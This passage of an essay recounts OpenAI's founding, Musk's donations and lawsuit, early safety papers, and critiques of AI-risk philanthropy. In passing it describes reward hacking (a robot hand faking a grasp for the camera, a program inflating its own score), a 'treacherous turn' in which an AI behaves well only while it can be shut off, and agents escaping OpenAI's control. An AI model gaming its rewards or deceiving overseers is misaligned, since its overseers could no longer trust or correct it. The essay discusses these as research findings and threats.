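These pauses slowed OpenAI down, and a company that cared only about winning might have carried on. But the August pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. A short pause to repair security is much easier to accept than the six-month delay required in Bostrom's example, at a time when stopping could mean losing the race.

### Did founding OpenAI speed up the race?

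Some critics thought OpenAI had made matters worse long before 2026. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that however dangerous DeepMind had been before, it became more dangerous once it had a credible close competitor. By publishing its research, OpenAI also made it easier for others to compete, including people who might not care about safety at all.

People from OpenAI then founded more competitors. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Musk and Altman had started OpenAI together because they distrusted Google, but eight years later Fortune (2023) described them as racing each other to build superintelligence. Musk again gave safety as a reason, this time because he thought a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity,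 according to *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023).

More laboratories can also mean more checks. Anthropic published its safety thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own three months later. Fortune reported that Musk has since proposed that competitors review each other's models for a week or two before release, so that they can "keep each other honest". Competitors have the expertise to do this, but they also have a reason to exaggerate problems to delay someone else's product, or to overlook them in the hope of the same favour later.

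It is hard to know how much of the competition OpenAI caused. DeepMind was already working on general AI, and Facebook and Baidu had their own laboratories. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and its successors. Google's openness helped a competitor catch up, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument. Without OpenAI, another company might have used the transformer in the same way a year or two later, or Google might have kept a long lead, which it could have used for safety work or to develop AI faster.

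If OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by 12 months but its research saved other laboratories 18 months of safety work, the world would be six months better prepared than without OpenAI. If those numbers were reversed, it would be six months worse prepared. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either number, and the events of 2026 don't provide one. Without OpenAI, the break-in might have happened at a laboratory with no safety team, where it could have been worse, or it might not have happened for years. OpenAI's pauses delayed systems that another company might have built with fewer precautions, or that nobody might have built so soon.

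## What the $1 billion pledge delivered and what donors could enforce

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in funding commitments in December 2015. OpenAI says the non-profit received about $130 million in donations, roughly 13% of the amount announced. The non-profit's tax returns show a similar total. Musk gave about $38 million, more than a quarter of the donations.

### Why most of the money never came

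Reported figures for Musk's own giving have fallen over time. He said in 2023 that he had donated about $100 million. In March 2025, Courthouse News reported $45 million and Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, put it at $44 million. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported $38 million. The $38 million figure is probably the best, because it also appears in reports of a January 2026 ruling, which came after both sides had handed over their evidence. But The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* still reported $44 million in May 2026.

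A pledge is a statement of what someone intends to give, and the founders announced no dates or conditions for theirs. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, especially if the charity has already spent money because of it. But suing donors may make it hard for a charity to attract new ones, and there is no sign that OpenAI ever tried to collect.

Musk privately promised to cover any shortfall in the $1 billion. Taken literally, this meant he owed more than $900 million, since the other donors gave about $92 million. But he made the promise during a discussion of what number to announce, which would have made it awkward to enforce as a debt.

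For the first year or so the gap hardly mattered, since the founders had planned to spend little. By July 2017 they wanted to spend far more. In emails OpenAI published, Sutskever asked to increase the laboratory's stock of graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000. He estimated that this would take up to $12 million in purchases and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He also thought that general AI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. If the true cost was close to $10 billion, the full $1 billion pledge would have covered only about a tenth of it.

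### What the donations paid for

OpenAI spent about $11 million in 2016, more than $7 million of it on pay and benefits. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget. That was more than the headline total of FLI's 37 grants, which FLI spread over three years.

Most of OpenAI's research in these years aimed to make AI more capable. Its researchers built a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained a robot hand and worked on language models. Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to be in the business of building "safe AGI": the best results in the field each year, more chips, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. He did not list safety research. He did report progress on defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a system misidentifies them. He expected to solve the problem completely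 within about seven weeks, but researchers were still breaking such defences years later.

Brockman paid more attention to safety in a long email to Musk in January 2018. He wanted OpenAI to put increasing effort into it, and wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least broadly, within three years. More than eight years later, the company lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

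OpenAI did contribute to two influential pieces of safety research. The first was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016. Its purpose was to turn general worries about AI into experiments that a machine learning researcher could run. The authors used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
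- Reward hacking: it gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: it can't ask its owner about every object on the floor, but it mustn't throw away a phone.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

OpenAI's donors deserve only a little of the credit for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané were at Google at the time, and John Schulman was the only author based at OpenAI. The other two, Christiano and Steinhardt, had both won FLI grants, and according to the acknowledgements, Christiano's grant supported his work on the paper. Musk had funded both OpenAI and FLI, so his money supported the paper through both. Amodei moved to OpenAI soon afterwards and led its safety research.

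### Learning from 900 comparisons

The second paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", came out in June 2017. Christiano and Amodei, by then both at OpenAI, wrote it with colleagues including Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They wanted to train systems on tasks that people can judge but can't easily describe. For example, it is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better.

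The method repeats three steps:

1. The system tries things out, and a person watches pairs of clips lasting a second or two and picks the better clip in each pair.
2. A neural network called a reward model learns to score the system's behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
3. The system practises getting high scores from the reward model, which produces new clips for the person to compare.

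If the reward model gives two clips total scores of A and B, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability eᴬ/(eᴬ + eᴮ). For scores of 2 and 1, that probability is about 73%. When the person disagrees with a prediction, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted probability of the person's choice.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons of its behavior, which took a person less than an hour. On a set of standard simulated movement tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training with a reward written by a programmer. Atari games required 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. In all these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did. This was progress on scalable oversight, because it would be impractical for a person to watch everything in a long training run.

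The method also had a flaw, which its inventors reported. When they trained a robot hand to grasp an object, it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Laidlaw and colleagues later criticised this weakness in RLHF.

Sutskever didn't tell Musk about this project in his update of 12 June 2017, the day the paper appeared. He described the work on Dota, robots and self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other, and ended by mentioning "a few more cool smaller projects". Learning from human preferences later became far more important to OpenAI than Dota did. A donor relying on these updates would have struggled to find out how much of his money paid for safety.

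### What Musk's instalments gave him

In February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails' index of trial exhibits. Musk eventually gave less than two-thirds of that $60 million. He paid in instalments, which gave the founders a continuing reason to keep him happy.

Musk had little formal control over the money he had already given. His first gifts went through YC Org, and later ones came from donor-advised funds at the investment firms Vanguard and Fidelity. According to a court order reproduced by FindLaw, he had been told the funds would own the money once he paid it in. But no one could make him pay the next instalment, so his influence came mostly from money he hadn't yet given.

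From June 2017, Sutskever sent Musk updates every two weeks. In the first, he said OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power wasn't a constraint. A month later, Brockman reported on a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, who handled communication between Musk and OpenAI. Brockman said Musk had told them to do what they needed to about the chips, had suggested which professional player their Dota program should face, and was going to ask other people for donations.

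Much of this was useful help, and any large donor would expect a few progress reports. The arrangement became a problem when Musk and the founders disagreed about who should control OpenAI.

### The fight over control

In the summer of 2017, Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit company. According to Brockman's notes of the July meeting, Musk said that a non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. In August, OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at a one-against-one version of Dota, and Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step. In September, his adviser Jared Birchall registered a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

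Zilis told Brockman that Musk seemed set on owning between 50% and 60% of the company. Musk then described how its board would work. He would have the right to appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. New investors and independent directors would dilute his share as the board grew:

| Size of board | Musk's seats | The three founders' seats | Other seats | Musk's share |
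|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He may well have meant it, but his proposal didn't require him to give up control. Each new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two members of a seven-person board could block an eighth. If Musk filled his four seats, his appointees could keep the board at seven for as long as he liked. The other founders could also block new directors, but that would only have preserved his majority.

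Sutskever and Brockman made much the same objection on 20 September, telling Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. They were also uneasy about Altman, and asked him why he wanted to be chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of valuable shares had made them careless about control.

Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

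This email helps both sides in the later lawsuit. It shows Musk using his money to keep OpenAI a non-profit, which he says he always wanted. But he had been negotiating to run a for-profit version himself the week before, so he evidently didn't object to every for-profit structure. OpenAI's summaries of the emails need checking against the originals. For example, its timeline says Musk told the founders in January 2018 that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. In the email it reproduces from 31 January, he suggested greatly expanding OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. The summary is fair about where he ended up, though, because OpenAI has also published an email from the next day in which he called Tesla the only path with a hope of competing with Google.

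Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December, he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change, and that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough because it needed billions every year.

### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

Altman had told Musk earlier that December that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. It could have stayed a smaller non-profit funded by donations, perhaps concentrating on safety research that didn't require the largest computers. The founders changed OpenAI's structure because they wanted to build AGI and thought they had to match Google's spending to do it.

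In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. Its "capped-profit" structure limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Altman later said the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

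According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers weren't willing to donate billions of dollars, but they would invest for a return. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, as much as all the donors together had pledged in 2015 and nearly eight times what they had paid.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would give up control. It dropped the plan to give up control in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. That October, the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which removed the cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

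The attorneys general also obtained commitments that no donor had obtained. On questions of safety and security, the directors must put the mission ahead of the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the non-profit, much like the Safety Board that Altman proposed in 2015, can require safety measures, including stopping the release of a model.

### What makes a gift a trust

Musk first sued in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, and Microsoft of helping them.

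A charitable trust is property that the holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. A donor creates one by handing over identifiable property and showing a clear intention to restrict its use, not just a hope that the charity will spend it well. Suppose two people each give $1 million to a hospital. One signs an agreement that the money can be spent only on a children's ward. The other sends a cheque after the director tells her about plans for the ward. If the hospital builds a car park instead, the first donor can show a judge the agreement, while the second has to prove from letters and conversations that her gift was conditional on the ward.

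Musk said he had attached two basic terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. He had emails about both subjects but no gift agreement.

Donors who can prove they restricted a gift may still lack standing, the legal right to sue. A charity's assets are supposed to benefit the public, so the state's attorney general is normally responsible for enforcing such restrictions. This keeps every small donor from suing over how a charity is run. But attorneys general supervise many charities and rarely take on cases like this, so a restriction may go unenforced.

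### The ruling of March 2025

On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to grant Musk, Zilis and xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. Courts grant these orders only when the person asking has a strong case, and the lack of a written agreement seriously weakened Musk's. Courthouse News reports that she rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" it had sought his donations on particular terms, but she called the question a toss-up and found the emails insufficient for such a high standard.

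Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, thought the headlines had missed how much of the ruling favoured Musk. The judge wrote that if a trust existed, fairness would favour protecting it, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Lovely took her to mean that she would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the EA Forum, disputes his reading. The sentence Lovely quotes supports the objection, because it depends on whether the gifts created a trust, which is a different question from who may sue over one. The judge called the existence of a trust a toss-up and did not say that OpenAI would lose.

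Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, gave Lovely a better reason to doubt the restructuring. He said a charity may normally change its purpose only when the old one is obsolete, as when the March of Dimes turned to other work after vaccines had nearly eliminated polio. OpenAI's purpose of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit was plainly not obsolete. He also thought that keeping control of OpenAI would serve that purpose better than any sum the non-profit could get for selling it. Dorff was discussing the plan to end the non-profit's control. The October 2025 version addresses only part of his objection, because the foundation now controls a company with much stronger obligations to outside shareholders than the one it controlled in 2019.

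In October 2025, OpenAI asked the court to reject the trust claim without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). It argued, among other things, that Musk couldn't sue because his money had passed through intermediaries. If the judge had agreed, anyone who gave through a donor-advised fund might have lost the right to enforce the terms of a gift. She ruled in January 2026 that Musk had standing despite the intermediaries, and sent the case to trial. According to FindLaw, neither side had identified any occasion when an intermediary failed to pass on his money as directed.

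### A verdict about timing

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's for-profit company to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts weren't specific enough to create a trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also pointed out that the non-profit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion.

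That is about 1,500 times everything donors gave, which is strong evidence against the charge that the charity had been left poor. It is less reassuring to a donor who wanted safe AI, because a charity can become rich by selling what it was meant to protect.

The verdict form told the nine jurors to decide first whether Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, and to stop if he had. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, they unanimously found that he had. The jury was advisory, so the decision was formally the judge's, and she adopted their finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the result: the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) were "dismissed as untimely". Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created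 a trust or whether anyone had breached it.

Musk's three claims could not cover harm that occurred before August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 respectively, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk argued that the limitation period should start when he discovered the wrongdoing. He had texted Altman that he was disturbed by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied in October 2022, two months after the latest of those dates, so if Musk had first learned of the problem then, all three claims would have been in time.

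Musk had discussed a for-profit company in 2017 and had read the capped-profit announcement before its publication in 2019. The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict, but the access that had given Musk influence as a donor made it hard for him to claim later that OpenAI had kept him uninformed.

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal. Fortune reported that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult. Other parts of the case are still open, including his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, and he ordinarily can't appeal until the judge has dealt with them. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary from the autumn of 2026, says she had not done so and he had filed no notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para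 marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. The xAI appeal reported over the summer concerns trade secrets.

The two sides could also settle. In July, the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. If they settle, a court may never decide whether OpenAI's donors had a trust to enforce.

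### What a donor would need in writing

*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a University of Western Australia commentary, concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold non-profits to their purpose. A law professor told Fortune in 2025 that without a binding contract, a donor can't control whether a charity converts. Musk had no written right to stop OpenAI's restructuring, whereas the investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 had the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

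An agreement that protected a donor would have to begin by stating a specific purpose. "For the benefit of humanity" is too vague, because almost any AI company can claim to pursue it. A court could more easily check whether money was used "for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and for no other use." If the money passes through a donor-advised fund, the fund should sign the agreement too, since it is legally the grantmaker.

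The donor also needs a right to sue and a way to know when to use it. The agreement could require the charity to give 90 days' notice of any change in its legal form and to certify every year that it has kept to the terms. A false certificate would then be a new breach with its own date, so the deadline for suing would have been less of an obstacle for someone in Musk's position. Any change to the terms should require a signature. Otherwise OpenAI could reasonably have treated Musk's "Yup" in January 2016 as consent to becoming less open.

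The Daily Journal valued OpenAI's for-profit company at $800 billion, and having to return $38 million would not deter a company of that size from breaking an agreement. A better clause would require the charity to transfer a share of its assets to another charity with the same purpose if it broke the agreement. This would also avoid a tax problem, because a donor who can easily take a gift back may not be able to deduct it. A charity might refuse to risk its future this way for one donor, but OpenAI had few donors as large as Musk in 2015 and might have accepted.

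Paying in instalments gives a donor much of this protection without a lawsuit, if the conditions for each payment concern the work. FLI's yearly reviews of its grantees worked this way. Musk could also stop paying, but the only condition was his own satisfaction, which by September 2017 depended partly on whether he would run the company.

Musk's two claimed terms would have done little for safety even if he had put them in writing. A non-profit can spend its whole budget on making AI more capable, and a duty to publish everything could force it to release a dangerous model. A donor who wants safety research has to reserve money for it and ask for accounts showing how it was spent. Reserving a fifth of Musk's $38 million this way would have secured $7.6 million for safety research at OpenAI, slightly more than FLI awarded to all 37 of its teams.

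## Whether the money went to the wrong problem

Some critics would have considered safety research the wrong use of donors' money even if every dollar had gone to it. In 2015 and 2016, prominent AI researchers said the danger was centuries away. A journalist argued that money for AI safety would do more good elsewhere, and a scholar of technology said that fear of superintelligence distracted from the people AI was already harming.

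### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, where Dario Amodei worked while he was advising Open Philanthropy. Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He reasoned that people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and some might die of pollution there, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives the full remark. The Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) reports that he repeated the comparison in December 2015, with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars, at a symposium that institute members had helped organise.

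Ng's evidence was that translation programs trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was right that people learn from much less data, and they still do compared with today's language models. But a program that learns inefficiently can still become very capable if a company gives it enough text and computing power.

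Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, was even more dismissive. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time" and thought it a mistake to worry about it in the next few hundred years. He thought a malevolent AI would need to understand the world, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have hands or tools that could outmanoeuvre theirs. Deep learning could label a picture of a cat without knowing that cats are more like dogs than salamanders, and a Roomba could circle a dirty patch until its sensor stopped detecting dirt without knowing that people or houses exist.

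Brooks also cited a study, co-written by Kaj Sotala, who later won FLI's smallest grant, of 95 predictions of human-level AI. Experts' predictions were no different from those of non-experts, and both groups tended to say that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, which is as good a reason to distrust his own forecast of centuries as a forecast of 20 years.

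Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argued instead in ITIF (2016) that talk of an AI apocalypse would frighten politicians and the public into supporting less AI research. He admitted the irony that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did. In January 2016 the foundation gave its annual "Luddite Award", for what it considers the year's worst anti-technology ideas, to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who received 27% of a public vote among ten nominees that the foundation had chosen. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the whole exercise "dumb".

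Atkinson's prediction has held up poorly. A month before the award, some of the people raising the alarm had founded OpenAI, which later attracted billions of dollars to AI. If their fears affected investment at all, they probably increased it.

### What anyone could study in 2015

Stuart Russell thought Ng and Brooks were arguing against the wrong fear. The danger he described comes from a machine that is very good at pursuing a badly chosen goal, and such a machine needn't be conscious or malicious. The Roomba, Brooks's own example, has no model of people but is harmless because it is weak. A much stronger machine that also lacked such a model wouldn't be harmless.

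In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell also changed Ng's analogy. Nobody was planning to overcrowd Mars, but companies were spending heavily on building general AI. He compared this to moving the human race to Mars without working out what people would breathe when they arrived. He also asked whether people who knew a large asteroid would hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. The asteroid comparison assumes a known date, which we don't have for AI. The point about air is stronger because it depends only on people making a serious attempt to get there.

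Scott Alexander gave a longer answer in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, a Slate Star Codex post from May 2015. His argument has five steps:

1. If humanity survives, it will eventually build human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Humanity's existence will eventually depend on that AI having goals aligned with ours.
4. Useful research on this is possible now.
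5. Since it is possible now, people should start, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps and about 50% confident in each of the last two. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps are true, the whole argument has a 21% to 25% chance of being right. That chance isn't high, but it is more than enough to justify concern about a problem that could end humanity. The figures also show that the real disagreement with Ng was over steps four and five.

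Alexander's readers challenged those steps, arguing that AI safety research done in 2015 might later look silly. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, they said, he might have recommended locking up the punch cards so that German spies couldn't read them.

Alexander replied that some problems affect almost any system that learns from rewards, whatever its design. He recalled a program that was supposed to evolve good code but instead changed its scoring function to give itself an absurdly high score. A superintelligence told to cure cancer might do the same to its count of cured patients, then seize more computers to store a bigger number. Researchers could study why people who know that electrodes in the brain could stimulate pleasure directly don't all want them.

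He also thought waiting for better systems could mislead researchers. An AI system trying to cure cancer has a reason to use methods people approve of while they can easily switch it off, and may change its methods only when they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". Tests on the weaker system would not reveal the problem. There might also be little time, because a survey of AI researchers had given a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, while philosophers had spent 345 years on Pascal's Wager without finding a general solution.

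### A rounding error

Dylan Matthews of Vox thought some people were defending AI safety with reasoning much like Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the possible reward is so large. Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google's offices in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August 2015, a month after FLI announced its grants. Musk, Bostrom and Russell spoke there on a panel about AI.

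Matthews admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming. But in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he reported that several attendees told him global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with preventing an AI apocalypse. He suspected that computer science graduates had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research.

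He objected to arithmetic from Bostrom, who estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² lives of 100 years each if people spread to other stars and learned to run human minds on computers. If this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of future lives is still 10⁵⁰. A donation that reduces the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save an expected 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

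Bostrom's stated conclusion was lower, a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The two results differ by a factor of ten billion, but this doesn't affect the argument, because either number is so much larger than the Earth's population that the future outweighs any present cause.

*My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints Matthews's example of a wizard who says that humanity is about to go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell. If you think there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves an expected 10³² lives. Something is wrong with a method that would have you pay every wizard who says this. Yudkowsky had named this problem "Pascal's Mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom had written about it himself.

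Matthews also thought the probabilities were made up. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might reduce the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an expected 10³⁵ lives, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save a hundred-trillionth of a life. He didn't believe anyone could tell which was right.

Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that 10⁻⁶⁶ is not a believable probability for anything. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. In the same scenario, Trump and Sanders have just tied in the presidential election, and the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times Matthews's lower figure for the probability that a donation succeeds.

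This is a good argument against 10⁻⁶⁶, but it doesn't show that 10⁻¹⁷ is right, or even that the donation helps. A gift meant to make AI safer could make it more dangerous, for example by funding a new laboratory that speeds up a race. If a donation is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, its expected value is zero however many people might live in the future. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a tiny change in those probabilities can switch the expected value from a huge benefit to a huge harm.

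Alexander said the AI risk movement rarely used the argument from tiny probabilities and didn't depend on it. He gave less than a third of his own donations to causes related to existential risk, and admitted he couldn't justify the figure. Another reply from within the movement, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, rejected the phrase "rounding error", arguing that people who escape hunger and disease become better educated and more productive, and that the effects last for generations.

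The philosopher David Thorstad has since challenged the large numbers themselves in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He starts from Bostrom's more conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which doesn't require space travel. On that estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. But the estimate assumes that humanity lasts about a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, people would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century the whole time, which a grant made in 2015 can't do.

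If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive about nine more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to ten. The gain is one century of human life, which is a lot, but far less than Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. His numbers make more sense if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk later falls almost to zero, perhaps because people have learned to control AI. That is possible, but donors who rely on his numbers have to believe it as well.

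### The case without astronomical numbers

Nobody needs 10⁵² future people to defend spending money on preventing extinction, because seven billion were alive in 2015. The table shows what Musk's $10 million would have achieved for a population of that size, depending on how far it reduced the chance of everyone dying:

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
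|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 | $140 |
| 1 in 1 million | 7,000 | $1,400 |
| 1 in 10 million | 700 | $14,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 70 | $140,000 |

At the time, GiveWell estimated that its best malaria charity could save a life for roughly $3,000. Musk's gift would have done as well if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by about one in two million. If that chance was 1%, the gift needed to remove one part in 20,000 of it. Any estimate of the actual reduction is still a guess, but people who know the research can argue about it sensibly.

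Open Philanthropy judged causes by how much was at stake (importance), how little others were doing (neglectedness) and how much extra money would help (tractability), and didn't rest its case on a calculation like this or Bostrom's. In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky called AI risk an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity" by these criteria. To judge importance, he considered the most extreme effects AI might have, even unlikely ones, as he also did for changes in American government policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*.

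Neglectedness was the easiest part to show. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI, the two main institutes, at about $1 million each. Its own grant of $1,186,000 equaled about 60% of their combined budgets, or 30% if Musk's first $2 million is added to those budgets. The world was spending nearly $3 billion a year on malaria, so the same grant would have increased that spending by about 0.04%. The first donations to a field can pay for obvious work that nobody has done, while a donation to a malaria charity mostly pays for more of something that already exists.

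Tractability was the weak point in the case for funding AI safety. Karnofsky called it only "reasonable". If nobody could do useful work on the problem yet, as Ng believed, its importance wouldn't matter. Alexander had also heard people in the field say that money was no longer its main constraint after Musk's gift, and he thought it needed capable people more.

This supports FLI's attempt to attract new researchers, but Matthews also warned that charities that mainly recruit people to a cause may end up with a movement that grows well without doing much to help anyone. A malaria charity can count deaths, whereas the papers and workshops FLI could count would have increased whether or not AI was becoming safer.

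How much good the money would otherwise have done also depended on the donor. There is no sign that Musk would otherwise have spent his $10 million on bed nets. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation did fund GiveWell's recommended charities, and at $3,000 per life saved, its contribution to FLI's competition could have saved about 400 people. Matthews's objection therefore applies more directly to the foundation's smaller gift than to Musk's.

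### Whether distant fears hide present harms

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars while AI was already making discrimination worse. She called the worry about superintelligence a distraction in the essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She observed that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, and suggested that the biggest threat they faced might be a machine smarter than they were. Boing Boing quotes her as saying that for people who already face bias, "the threats are here".

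Her most serious example was software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit more crimes. The New York Times (2016) reported that ProPublica had found the software twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as high risk compared with white defendants, and half as likely to wrongly label them as low risk. The company that made it kept the formula secret, so judges could do little to check how it made its predictions.

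The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 70% of people with a high score reoffend and 30% of people with a low score do, in each of two groups of 200:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 100 people, 70 reoffend | 50 people, 35 reoffend |
| Low scores | 100 people, 30 reoffend | 150 people, 45 reoffend |
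| People who don't reoffend | 100 | 120 |
| Share of them with a high score | 30% | 12.5% |

A score means the same thing in both groups, but someone in group A who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high one. Researchers soon proved that no scoring system can be fair in both senses unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness to require of the software. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called the problem of choosing the right requirement validity, so addressing Crawford's example took some of the same research as addressing the danger she called a distraction.

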